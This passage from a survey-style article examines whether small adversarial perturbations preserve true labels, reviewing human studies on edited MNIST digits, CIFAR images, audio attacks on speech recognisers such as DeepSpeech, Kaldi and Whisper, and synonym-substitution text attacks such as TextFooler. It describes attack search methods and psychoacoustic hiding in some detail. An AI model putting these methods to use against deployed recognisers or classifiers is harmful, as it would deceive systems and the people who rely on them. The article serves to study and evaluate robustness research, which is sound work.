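|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 (about 25 pixels) | 55% | – |
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| ℓ∞, 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The assumption that small edits preserve the true label therefore fails at MNIST's usual perturbation limit of 0.3, even though the closest images from different classes in the dataset are 0.88 apart.

A model that always agreed with people would change its answer on every successful edit, and the usual test would count each change as an error. These results therefore limit its robust accuracy on these digits to at most 79% at a budget of 0.3, and the hand-made edits suggest a limit of about 12% at 0.4. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network scored 89% at 0.3, so it must have kept the old label on some digits that people would relabel.

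### Robust and certified models on the edited digits

The next table shows how often three models agreed with people's new label when an edit had changed the label people gave. The second model was trained with Mądry and colleagues' method at a budget of 0.3. The third, Binary-ABS, comes from *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*.

| Edits | Undefended network | Trained at ℓ∞ 0.3 | Binary-ABS |
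|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 80% | 56% | 47% |
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| ℓ∞, 0.4 | 51% | 16% | 8% |

The undefended network agreed with people most often in every row, although it is by far the worst of the three by the usual test, with 0% robust accuracy at both ℓ∞ budgets. Binary-ABS has 60% robust accuracy at 0.4 but agreed with people on only 8% of the successful edits of that size. All the models agreed with people less often at 0.3 than at 0.4, because a smaller edit is less likely to change a model's answer. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, since at most a few dozen edits succeeded at 0.3.

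Binary-ABS turns each pixel black or white before it classifies the image. With a threshold of 0.5, a black pixel can brighten by 0.49 without any effect. Someone could add the missing strokes of a 4 to a 1 in a grey just below the threshold, and the model would still receive the same 1. Jacobsen and colleagues show two digits that people read as a 1 and a 4 but that become identical after thresholding.

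A robustness certificate doesn't help here. Tramèr and colleagues tested a model with a proven accuracy of at least 87% on MNIST's test images under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. Across all 100 automated edits of that size, the model gave the original label 96% of the time, while people changed theirs on 37% of the edits. Its labels matched people's on 63%, according to the paper's main text (the introduction gives 60%), as one would expect from a model whose output hardly ever changes. On the 50 hand-made edits, they matched 12% of the time, about as often as random guesses among ten digits would.

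The proof is still correct, but it covers only the model's answer, not the true label.

Tramèr and colleagues attribute such a model's success on ordinary digits to the way MNIST was prepared. Its digits are centred, upright and almost purely black and white, so the data contain nothing like the edited digits. This preparation can also create accidental clues that are very hard to change with small edits. For example, the number of pixels above half brightness is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, though presumably not in handwriting generally.

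A toy task illustrates this. Each input has a first value of 0.5 or −0.5, whose sign alone determines the true label. In the cleaned data, a second value of 1 or −1 almost always has the same sign as the first. A model that uses only the second value is therefore almost always right, and no change of 0.99 or less can alter its answer. But changing the first value by just over 0.5 can alter the true label without changing the model's answer.

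### Smaller budgets, varied training data and flexible labels

A smaller budget makes the test fairer, but training against it can still make a network too insensitive to larger changes. Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks at ℓ∞ budgets from 0 to 0.4 and found that the networks trained at larger budgets agreed less with people on the edited digits. Even those trained at budgets below 0.1 agreed less than an undefended network did. Mądry and colleagues had also found that the benefits of such training hardly extend beyond the training budget, so it offers little protection against larger changes to make up for this.

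The extent of this insensitivity on photographs is less clear. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies large changes that leave a model's answer unchanged, and calls it an open question whether robustness to small changes also protects against them.

A second reply is to vary the training data so that the accidental clues disappear. Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted the training digits before adding the adversarial change. Networks trained this way matched human labels more often than those trained on the usual digits. They were also harder to train to high robust accuracy at large budgets, which is a good sign if that accuracy partly consists of keeping a digit's original label after its true label has changed. But at large training budgets they still matched human labels less often than the undefended network did.

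In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022), Addepalli, Jain and colleagues tried to avoid training on labels that no longer fit the altered image. They worked mainly on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, twice the usual ℓ∞ bound. An attack that large can make a frog look partly like a deer, but standard adversarial training still teaches the model to answer "frog". When they raised the training bound from 8/255 to 16/255, one standard method's accuracy on unaltered images fell from 81% to 65%.

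Their own method alternates between two kinds of altered image once the change allowed in training passes 12/255. For one kind, the attack is penalised for increasing LPIPS, a neural-network estimate of how different two images look to people. The model is trained to give these images the same prediction as the originals. The other kind has no such penalty, and the model is trained to give a prediction between those it gives for the original and for an even more strongly altered version. They report better robustness than earlier methods at both 8/255 and 16/255. Because the method uses the model's own predictions in place of people's judgments, training can repeat the model's mistakes about when a label has changed. They also assume that changes of up to 8/255 preserve the label.

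### People's errors at the usual budget for photographs

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained a network that reached 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255 under AutoAttack, a record at the time. Three team members then labelled the 2,629 altered images that the network got wrong, with no time limit, and afterwards labelled the originals. OpenAI's GPT-4 also labelled the altered images.

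People's accuracy was 25% lower on the altered images than on the originals. Assuming they would label the other 7,371 altered images correctly, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%. The researchers had fitted curves to the results of many training runs to predict how robustness grows with computing power and data, and these curves also level off at about 90%.

They classed an altered image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one rater gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the raters made the same mistake as the network, and the image often clearly showed a different kind of object from the one in the original label. The rest were too ambiguous to recognise. Removing all 727 raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%.

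So at least some of the "errors" at the standard budget are correct answers about changed images, although the share is uncertain. All three people belonged to the research team, and the rule doesn't require that anyone recognised the original, so some of the 727 images may have been hard to read from the start. But AutoAttack was looking for the network's errors, not for changes of label, so some of the other 7,371 images may also have a neighbour within the budget that people would label differently.

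Some informal evidence also comes from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) describes showing a lecture audience two images altered within 8/255 to fool a robust model. Given a short list of classes, most of the audience chose the same wrong labels as the model, "road" for a house and "mountain" for the sea. Two images are too few to show how often this happens, and a short list makes it easier to pick the wrong answer.

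In both cases the attack targeted a robust model, which seems to matter a great deal. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) altered ImageNet photographs and showed each one for 0.2 seconds to people recruited online, who chose among nine kinds of animal. Changes designed to fool an ordinary network had almost no effect on people. When the changes were designed to fool an adversarially trained network, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category at an ℓ2 budget of 30. They could also steer people towards a chosen category 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Varying the viewing time between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds made little difference.

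This suggests that as models become more robust, the changes that still fool them are more likely to fool people too. But the budget of 30 is far above the usual one for ImageNet. Changing all 150,528 colour values in one of these photographs by 4/255 gives an ℓ2 length of only about 6, so the experiment doesn't show that labels change within the usual budget.

More recent studies of photographs have measured whether people notice a change rather than whether it changes the true label. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), people looking for altered images identified 27% of them at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports that changes of 8/255 had an average LPIPS score of 0.067, slightly less than the 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing the image. A change that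 people notice may still leave the label as it was, although one they can't notice can hardly alter what they see in a photograph. Bartoldson and colleagues say that researchers still need to find out how much invalid images affect benchmarks other than CIFAR-10.

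## Speech recognition and changes that listeners do not hear

Recorded speech is more like a photograph than text or tables are. A typical recording has 16,000 samples per second, each a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767. An attacker can change every sample slightly, just as they can change every pixel in a photograph, and people will not notice either change if it is faint enough.

A speech recogniser returns a whole sentence instead of one label from a short list. People hear loudness roughly in ratios, so a hiss that is obvious in a silent room may be hard to notice on a busy street. A loud sound can also make a quieter one inaudible, so whether anyone notices a change depends on what else they can hear at that moment.

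### What counts as a changed answer

If any change in the transcript counts, a change to the audio is adversarial even if it alters only one letter. Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Audio Adversarial Examples* that turning "test sentence" into "test sentense" does little for an attacker, so they looked for the smallest change to the audio that makes the recogniser return a sentence chosen in advance.

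Other researchers measure the damage by word error rate, which is the number of words that the recogniser replaces, drops or inserts, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. If it transcribes "turn the light off" as "turn the lights of", two of the four words are wrong and the rate is 50%. The rate can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors.

Carlini and Wagner attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, a neural network that splits a recording into 50 frames per second. For each frame, the network gives a probability to every letter, to a space and to a blank symbol. Merging adjacent repeated symbols and then deleting the blanks turns a sequence of symbols, one per frame, into a phrase. Several sequences can produce the same phrase, so the phrase's probability is the sum of their probabilities. Suppose a recording has two frames, and for each the network gives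 "a" a probability of 0.6 and the blank 0.4. The phrase "a" can come from two "a"s (0.36), "a" then a blank (0.24), or a blank then "a" (0.24), so its probability is 0.84.

The negative logarithm of this probability gives a loss for the whole sentence. As in the image searches, the researchers turned the condition on the answer into a penalty. For a target sentence t, they minimised

‖δ‖₂² + c · loss(x + δ, t), with the peak of δ below a limit

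and kept lowering the limit until the search failed. They tried 100 recordings with ten wrong sentences each, and the recogniser returned exactly the chosen sentence every time.

A second version of the search stopped adjusting the audio for a letter once that letter was the most likely symbol in its frame. It also gave each letter its own constant c, because some letters are harder to produce than others. The resulting changes to the audio were quieter, but they reliably produced the target sentence only when the recogniser chose the most likely symbol in each frame. When the recogniser compared many possible sequences, it often produced a slightly different sentence.

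### Decibels and what they leave out

Carlini and Wagner measured each change by its peak relative to the recording's peak:

size in decibels = 20 · log₁₀(peak of the change / peak of the recording)

If the change peaks at 100 and the recording at 10,000, the ratio is 1/100. Its base-10 logarithm is −2, and multiplying by 20 gives a size of −40 dB. Each further drop of 20 dB makes the change's peak ten times smaller.

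With the first version, their changes averaged −31 dB, about 1/35 of the recording's peak, and 95% fell between −15 and −45 dB. With the second version, the average was −38 dB. Each extra character in the target sentence added about 0.1 dB. Making classical music transcribe as speech took louder changes, averaging −20 dB.

For any one recording, this measure is the ℓ∞ norm on a logarithmic scale, so it depends only on the loudest moments. Suppose the loudest word peaks at 10,000 and the background noise in the pause before it peaks at 50. A change that peaks at 100 throughout scores −40 dB, even though it is twice as loud as the background noise in the pause.

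Carlini and Wagner acknowledged that the decibel measure might be imperfect, but expected a small enough change to be imperceptible. They compared −31 dB to the difference in loudness between a person talking and the background noise of a quiet room. But people may well notice that noise once the talking stops, so a change at that level may not always be imperceptible.

Some later papers nevertheless treated such figures as limits of hearing. *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations* (2019) cites earlier work for the view that human ears tolerate changes from −15 to −45 dB. Carlini and Wagner's 95% interval has the same endpoints, but it described how loud their changes were, not what listeners heard.

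Absolute limits don't ensure that a change is inaudible either. According to *WaveGuard* (2021), a change with a peak of 500 is fairly perceptible, though that is less than 1% of the range an audio sample can take. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 images is about 3% of a pixel's range.

Many papers use the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the energy of the whole recording with that of the change. A higher ratio means a quieter change, and at 20 dB the change's ℓ2 length is a tenth of the recording's. For any one recording, a limit on this ratio is therefore equivalent to a limit on the change's ℓ2 length.

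### Hiding a change under louder sounds

A loud tone at 1,000 hertz makes it harder to hear a fainter tone at a nearby frequency, but has much less effect on tones at distant frequencies. MP3 compression uses this effect, called masking, to discard detail that listeners would not hear. A masking model calculates how loud an added sound can be before people hear it, for each short stretch of a recording and each band of frequencies.

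Suppose the thresholds in three bands are 40, 35 and 10 dB. A change with levels of 38, 30 and 8 dB is below all of them, so the model predicts that nobody will hear it. A change with 20 dB in each band should be audible because it exceeds the third threshold by 10 dB, but it has only about 1/24 of the first change's energy. Any norm based on total energy would therefore rate the first change as larger, even though it should be harder to hear.

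Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues used the MP3 thresholds to attack Kaldi, a widely used open-source recogniser, in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018). At each step, their search made smaller adjustments where the change was close to its threshold. A setting let the change exceed the thresholds by a chosen number of decibels.

Strictly limiting how far the changes could exceed the hearing thresholds made the search much harder. After 500 steps on speech recordings, Kaldi's transcripts had a word error rate of 2% against the attacker's sentence with no limit, and 138% with the limit set to allow no excess. But with up to 5,000 steps, at most 9 of 100 attempts failed at any setting tested. Even at the strictest setting, some of the change exceeded the thresholds, because altering one frequency also affects its neighbours.

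In a soundproof room, 22 people typed out what they heard. Their word error rate was 12.59% on the original recordings and 12.61% on the altered ones, and nobody wrote down the hidden sentence. In a second test, 30 people compared the quality of altered recordings with the original. They rated recordings altered with the thresholds clearly higher than those altered without them, but usually rated the original highest. So people could often hear the changes in a direct comparison, although the changes did not affect what people understood.

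Asking people to type what they hear can also miss partial understanding. *Can you hear me now?* (2020) tested a different kind of sound, garbled commands that machines recognise but people supposedly can't. When participants had to identify the next word of the hidden phrase, they were right 67.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, removed the norm limit in the second of two search stages. The first stage finds a fairly small ℓ∞ change that produces the target sentence. The second penalises the average amount by which the change exceeds the masking thresholds. The search increases this penalty while the recogniser still returns the target, and reduces it when the attack fails. The attack made Lingvo, then a state-of-the-art recogniser, return the exact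 target sentence for all 1,000 recordings tested.

They then recruited 80 people online to compare these changes with those from Carlini and Wagner's method.

| Question to listeners | Original recording | Carlini and Wagner's changes | Masked changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there any noise? (share saying yes) | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| Which sounds more natural? (share choosing the original over the altered version) | – | 82% | 66% |
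| Is it identical to the original? (share saying yes) | 85% | 24% | 76% |

Some listeners could evidently hear the masked changes, because the figure in the second row would be 50% if nobody could. Masking still has a very large advantage over the older method, but the advantage shrank when Qin and colleagues designed the changes to keep working after simulated room echoes. Listeners then heard noise in 83% of the masked recordings, compared with 6% of the originals.

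Online tests are weak evidence that a change is inaudible, because researchers can't control listeners' headphones or hearing, as *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (2021) points out. Masking did less well in a later test, reported in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023), where 25 listeners judged 82% of the original recordings to be clean, but only 36% of those with masked changes.

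The standard thresholds therefore seem too high for this purpose. In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) lowered them by a further 12 dB, which cuts the permitted amplitude to a quarter. They attacked four networks that remove background noise from speech. Audio and multimedia experts generally could not hear the changes, yet the networks' output was unintelligible. The researchers had little success making the networks output particular speech, which is probably harder than making the output unintelligible.

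A defence can also use masking. *Dompteur* (2021) modifies Kaldi so that it ignores sounds people can't hear. Attackers could still fool it, but a listening test confirmed that their changes had become audible.

### Testing the usual decibel limit on listeners

Vadillo and Santana (2020), in *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, tested whether listeners notice changes that satisfy the usual limit. They took this limit to be −32 dB, based on earlier papers. They attacked a small network that recognises one-second spoken commands such as "yes", "stop" and "left".

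For each command, they computed a single change meant to fool the network on any recording of that word. The average size of the change was below −40 dB for every command, well within the limit. Eighteen people then heard an original clip and its altered version, followed by one of the two again, and had to say which one was repeated.

| Loudness of the original clip | Correct answers |
|---|---|
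| Quiet | 97.2% |
| Medium | 91.7% |
| Loud | 55.6% |

Guessing would give 50%, so listeners reliably noticed the changes in quiet and medium clips. There were only 36 trials at each level, and the 95% confidence interval for loud clips is 38% to 72%, so some people may have heard those changes too. A later version, *On the human evaluation of universal audio adversarial perturbations* (2022), used 36 listeners and reached the same conclusion about the usual measures.

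Much of the problem comes from the silence around the word. Vadillo and Santana propose measuring the spoken part and the background separately, and using average levels as well as peaks. In the background, the average level of most changes exceeded −32 dB, and about half exceeded −20 dB. Their sound samples for *On the Human Evaluation of Audio Adversarial Examples* include one that measures −35 dB by the usual method and −8 dB by theirs.

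These results show that −32 dB is a poor limit, but they don't show that the smallest changes are audible. A single change that works for every recording of a word has to be larger than one made for a particular recording. When the researchers first tried changes for particular recordings, they considered them too faint to be worth testing on listeners.

### Speech recognisers in 2025 and 2026

Recent recognisers make very few errors in ordinary noise. *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3* (2025) reports tests of two multilingual models on read English with added music and noise. Parakeet's word error rate was 1.92% with almost no noise and 2.15% at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB. It reached 12.21% only at −5 dB, where the noise has about three times the energy of the speech. Canary made slightly fewer errors with a little noise than with none, probably because its training data included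 noisy recordings.

Noise that an attacker designs is far more damaging. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) attacked Wav2Vec 2.0, a widely used recogniser from 2020, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB. Their method uses a language model to predict the next words from the first few seconds of speech, then generates three seconds of interference before the person says those words. The word error rate rose from 2.05% to 35.63%. Parakeet and Canary made hardly any extra errors with ordinary noise of ten times that energy, although the comparison isn't exact because the models differ.

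With no delay before the interference, this method also did more damage than projected gradient descent, even though projected gradient descent could use the entire recording and its correct transcript. Projected gradient descent therefore did not find the most damaging change, and the true worst case at 20 dB may be well above 35.63%. Xie and colleagues chose the signal-to-noise ratio because norms are a poor measure of audibility, but the ratio is a rescaled ℓ2 norm and has much the same weakness.

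The errors also depend on how a recogniser produces text. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, predicts each piece of text partly from what it has already written. According to *TransferBreaker* (2026), adversarial changes can make it repeat itself or write fluent sentences unrelated to the recording. In one case, a Portuguese sentence about a late train became a subtitle credit and a thank-you for watching. Whisper's word error rate on Arabic reached 164%. Recognisers that work frame by frame, such as DeepSpeech, mostly replace or drop words locally. Readers can often spot those errors, but nothing in a fluent invented sentence shows that the transcript is wrong.

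Changes that make a speech recognizer output a chosen sentence can stop working when the model's numerical precision changes. *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (2026) reports attacks on Whisper that succeeded on every clip when the model calculated with 32-bit numbers. On one set of 100 clips, 72% of these attacks failed when the model used a 16-bit format instead. Such failures would be expected if the altered recordings lie only just across the decision boundary. An attacker who knows that the precision may vary could presumably look for a change that works at every setting.

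Audio-language models take sound and a written question and return a written answer. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) tested one of them, Qwen2, with small changes computed on Wav2Vec 2.0. The answers mostly kept their meaning. This is weak evidence about Qwen2's own radius, because a search on another model isn't designed to find Qwen2's nearest boundary. These models can be unstable even without an attacker. *SoundVote* (2026) cites studies in which added silence or noise lowered the models' accuracy, and others in which background sounds that didn't affect how people judged a speaker's emotion led models to the wrong answer.

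### When a small change alters the word

The label-preservation assumption holds up well in these experiments, even for changes that people can hear. In Vadillo and Santana's test, listeners misidentified 4 altered clips and 9 originals. In *SirenAttack* (2019), people recognised 93.5% of unaltered commands and 92% of altered ones, and never heard the attacker's target word.

But these attackers were trying to fool a machine rather than change what people heard. A small change designed to do that could have more effect on listeners, because some words differ only by a faint sound. Suppose the vowel in "safe" peaks at an amplitude of 10,000 and the soft "f" at 200. Removing the "f" is a change of −34 dB, which is within the −32 dB limit, and a listener might then hear "say". If the listener did, and a recogniser still returned "safe", that would be an invariance failure.

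A masking threshold would rule this change out. If people can hear the "f", it is above the threshold, and so is the change that removes it. A change that listeners can't hear can't alter which word they hear, so a limit based on hearing justifies the label-preservation assumption, while a decibel limit doesn't. This justification requires accurate thresholds, and the listening tests suggest that the standard ones are too high.

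The true label of a sentence is also harder to establish than that of a digit. In a study by Schönherr and colleagues, listeners got about one word in eight wrong when transcribing unaltered recordings, partly because the texts were difficult and none of the listeners were native English speakers. An average over such transcripts can show that a change leaves speech intelligible, but it could easily hide an occasional "safe" that had become "say".

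## Sentiment classifiers and synonym substitution

A change to a recording can be too faint to hear, but anyone who compares two versions of a text can see every change. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), Morris, Lifland and colleagues conclude that text has no clear counterpart to an indistinguishable change to an image. An attacker can at best hope that readers think the new text means the same as the original.

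Much of the research on this uses sentiment classifiers, which label a review as positive or negative. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) point out in *Elephant in the Room* that even changing "good" to "tolerable" can reverse a review's sentiment.

The search methods for images don't work directly on text either. A language classifier represents each word as a vector, and a gradient search can move that vector a short way, but the new point usually doesn't correspond to any word. One solution is to use the word whose vector is nearest to the new point. Xu and colleagues tried this with versions of the fast gradient sign method and DeepFool, and the results were mostly incoherent text.

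Researchers instead combined several rough measures of closeness. The simplest is the edit distance, the smallest number of character or word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. A second compares the vectors of the old and new words by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A third does the same with vectors for whole sentences. Many attacks also check parts of speech or run a grammar checker.

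Setting a minimum cosine similarity between word vectors of length 1 also sets a maximum ℓ2 distance between them. Morris and colleagues show that two such vectors with cosine similarity c are √(2 − 2c) apart, so a minimum similarity of 0.5 allows a distance of up to 1, and a minimum of 0.9 allows up to about 0.45.

### TextFooler and genetic search

TextFooler, which Jin and colleagues introduced in 2019, became one of the most widely used attacks of this kind. It requires access only to the classifier's scores. Suppose a classifier gives the review "The acting is superb and the story is charming" a 0.95 probability of being positive.

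TextFooler first deletes each word in turn to see how much the score falls. If deleting "superb" lowers it to 0.70, "charming" to 0.80 and "acting" to 0.94, the search starts with "superb". TextFooler looks for replacements among the words with the nearest vectors, using vectors that researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. It discards candidates that are a different part of speech, have a vector too dissimilar to the original word's, or change the sentence's vector too much.

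Suppose "magnificent" and "grandiose" remain and give scores of 0.85 and 0.60. Neither flips the label, so TextFooler keeps "grandiose", which lowers the score more, and moves on to "charming". Replacing "charming" with "quaint" lowers the score to 0.45, which changes the label to "negative", and the search stops after changing two words.

TextFooler's search is greedy, so it can miss a smaller change. If "quaint" alone would have lowered the score to 0.48, one substitution was enough. The number of words TextFooler changes is therefore only an upper bound on the smallest number needed to change the decision, as with the searches for images.

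An earlier attack by Alzantot and colleagues uses a genetic algorithm. It keeps a population of altered reviews, favours those that lower the score most, and combines and alters them further, so it can try combinations that a greedy search would never reach. Morris and colleagues compared the two searches on short film reviews under TextFooler's limits. The genetic search succeeded on 95.0% of reviews and changed 17.2% of the words on average, while the greedy search succeeded on 91.1% and changed 18.9%. But the genetic search needed 3,226 queries per review, compared with 77 for the greedy search.

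Earlier papers reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than for the genetic attack. The comparison shows that this was because TextFooler had looser limits on which words it could substitute, requiring a cosine similarity of only 0.5, while the genetic attack required 0.75.

Extreme probabilities can disrupt TextFooler's search, just as defensive distillation disrupted earlier searches on images. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) divided a sentiment classifier's logits by a very small constant. Its accuracy under TextFooler rose from 17.82% to 54.35%, because deleting a word hardly affected the score and the search could no longer identify which words mattered. Most of this apparent robustness disappears if the attacker rescales the logits first.

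### Four constraints on altered texts

Morris and colleagues sorted the requirements for an adversarial text into four kinds and illustrated each with an altered version of Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

| Constraint | What it requires | A change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | the text means the same | "summer's" becomes "winter's" |
| Grammar | the change adds no grammatical errors | "compare" becomes "compares" |
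| Overlap | few characters differ | heavy misspelling, such as "5umm3r's" |
| Non-suspicion | readers don't suspect a change | "Shall I" becomes "Am I gonna" |

Which of these matter depends on the attacker. A plagiarist, for example, needs correct grammar. Keeping the meaning usually keeps the true label. An exception is the task of telling modern English from Shakespeare's, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" changes the label but not the meaning.

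The researchers then checked whether TextFooler and the genetic attack met these constraints. For each attack and dataset, they took 100 successful examples, showed them next to the originals, and asked ten people per example whether the changes preserved the meaning. The scale ran from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and they set the pass mark at 4 (agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. Earlier studies had often asked only how similar the texts were, and people tend to call two sentences similar if they share most of their words.

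One film review said that the makers "deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". TextFooler changed this to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT, a widely used language network, switched its label from "positive" to "negative". "Negative" is arguably the correct label for the new sentence, but the usual test counts it as an error.

LanguageTool, an automatic grammar checker, found more errors in 50% of the texts altered by TextFooler, and in 32% of those altered by the genetic attack, than in the originals. Many were errors that people rarely make. Across 3,115 texts, mistakes like "can't compares" rose from 25 to 328. People shown a mixture of original and altered short reviews told them apart 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

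Morris and colleagues next set limits to match people's judgments. They asked people about pairs of words at different levels of similarity and raised the minimum similarity for word vectors to 0.9. They also asked about whole texts and set the minimum for sentence vectors at 0.98. They rejected any substitution in which LanguageTool found a new error. TextFooler's search gave very different results against BERT with these limits.

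| Data | Meaning score, old limits | Meaning score, new limits | Attack success, old limits | Attack success, new limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp (reviews of businesses) | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR (one-sentence film reviews) | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI (does one sentence imply another?) | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI (the same task, more varied texts) | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

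The limit on word vectors made the most difference. Without it, success rates returned to between 53% and 87%, whereas removing the grammar check raised them by less than two percentage points.

Some of the remaining examples are convincing. BERT labelled "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative but labelled it positive when "film" became "films", even though no reader would take the edited sentence as praise.

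Strict limits also exclude harmless substitutions, so the lower success rates are better read as a rough minimum for how often a valid change exists than as evidence that more than 80% of the original examples were invalid. For example, one reviewer wrote that a film could be "a passable date film". Replacing "passable" with "presentable" reversed BERT's classification and seems to leave the sentiment unchanged, yet the search found no permitted change to this review under the new limits.

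### Why automatic filters miss bad substitutions

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, looked for the source of the bad substitutions. They began with an attack that takes its candidates from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. WordNet lists "urge" as a synonym of "recommend", but only in the sense of pushing for something, so it doesn't fit "I highly recommend it". The attack didn't take word sense into account. Of the 26,600 words it replaced in news items, only 20.2% got a synonym in the right sense, and 75.4% got a synonym of another sense.

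Searching for the nearest word vectors gave even fewer synonyms. Among the 30 nearest words, an average of 0.22 were synonyms in the right sense and 1.01 were synonyms in another sense. About 27 were neither synonyms nor other forms of the same word.

The filters remove only some of these. Word vectors separated synonyms from antonyms almost perfectly but were poor at separating the right sense of a word from a wrong one. They also rated other forms of the same word, such as "recommends" for "recommend", as closer than true synonyms. Sentence vectors barely distinguished synonyms from antonyms. A text's similarity to the original stayed at roughly 0.8 or more even after several of its words were replaced with random common ones, and attacks often set the minimum similarity at about 0.85 or lower.

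The grammar checker, LanguageTool, also missed errors. Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form, and it reported an average of 0.97 errors. This weakens one of Morris and colleagues' results, since they used LanguageTool both to filter the texts and to confirm that no errors remained. It also helps explain why swaps such as "film" to "films" passed their stricter limits.

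But WordNet is stricter than necessary as a test of whether the true label survives. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026), a genetic search fooled a news classifier by changing "Congress" to "Senate" and "final" to "ultimate". "Congress" and "Senate" don't mean the same thing, but the news item's topic, and so its true label, stays the same.

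### Whether readers keep the label

Two studies asked readers for the sentiment of altered reviews. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) surveyed 378 people about reviews of at most 50 words, altered by nine attacks. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) used 170 IMDB reviews and also had 43 participants try to fool the classifier. These participants could replace only single words, saw the classifier's response after each attempt, and were told to preserve the sentiment and grammar.

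The table gives the share of successful adversarial texts for which readers still chose the original label.

| Source of the changes | Dyrmishi and colleagues | Mozes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 93% |
| Genetic search | 84.2% | 86% |
| SememePSO (substitutes from a dictionary of meanings) | 63.5% | 82% |
| BAE (substitutes that BERT predicts from the context) | 55.4% | 82% |
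| People | – | 58% |

In a study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, readers labelled 71.86% of all altered texts correctly. The researchers interpret the other 28.14% as cases where the attacks changed the label people gave, but readers also mislabelled 11.22% of the unaltered reviews, so the changes themselves account for about 17 percentage points. For TextFooler, the error rate differed from that for unaltered reviews by about 3 points, which was not statistically significant.

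These results are much more favorable to TextFooler than the meaning scores were. A sentence can lose much of its meaning and remain clearly negative, and robust accuracy depends only on the label. The higher figures from Mozes and colleagues probably also reflect the length of IMDB reviews, which leaves readers plenty of other evidence after a few words change. Those figures omit texts with an exactly neutral average rating, and this omission may raise them slightly.

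People fooled the classifier on 48.8% of the reviews, but only 58% of those texts kept their sentiment, so they produced a valid example for roughly a quarter of the reviews. They weren't better than the best algorithms at preserving sentiment or at sounding natural, though they needed far fewer attempts. Their valid examples took 10.9 queries on average, compared with 515 for TextFooler and 3,558 for the genetic search. (The first figure leaves out the queries used to highlight influential words for the participants.)

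In Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey, readers suspected that a computer had altered 60.33% of the adversarial texts and 21.43% of the originals. They found texts with more altered words more suspicious and less clear, but the number of altered words had no detectable effect on whether they chose the original label. Counting altered words is therefore a poor way to decide which changes preserve the label, even though it is the closest equivalent of a norm.

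For a larger benchmark, *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) applied TextFooler and other attacks to several language tasks, including sentiment, and used people to remove invalid texts. They kept an example only if at least four of five people agreed on its label and that label matched the original. This filtering reduced TextFooler's success rate on sentiment from 95.38% to 8.97%.

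Automatic filters removed 60–80% of the adversarial texts before people reviewed them, because the texts failed to fool other models or changed more than 15% of the words. Of the rest, 30–40% failed because people disagreed about the label, and 20–30% because the label had changed. The paper's abstract therefore overstates how many texts people rejected when it says that around 90% either changed the meaning or misled people.

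The surviving texts were still hard for language models. DeBERTa, which did best on average, scored 60.86% on the new benchmark and 92.67% on the ordinary one. This is good evidence that valid adversarial texts exist and can fool several models. It doesn't show how common they are, because the automatic filters selected texts that fooled more than one model, and the benchmark also includes examples that people wrote.

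### Attacks and judges in 2025 and 2026

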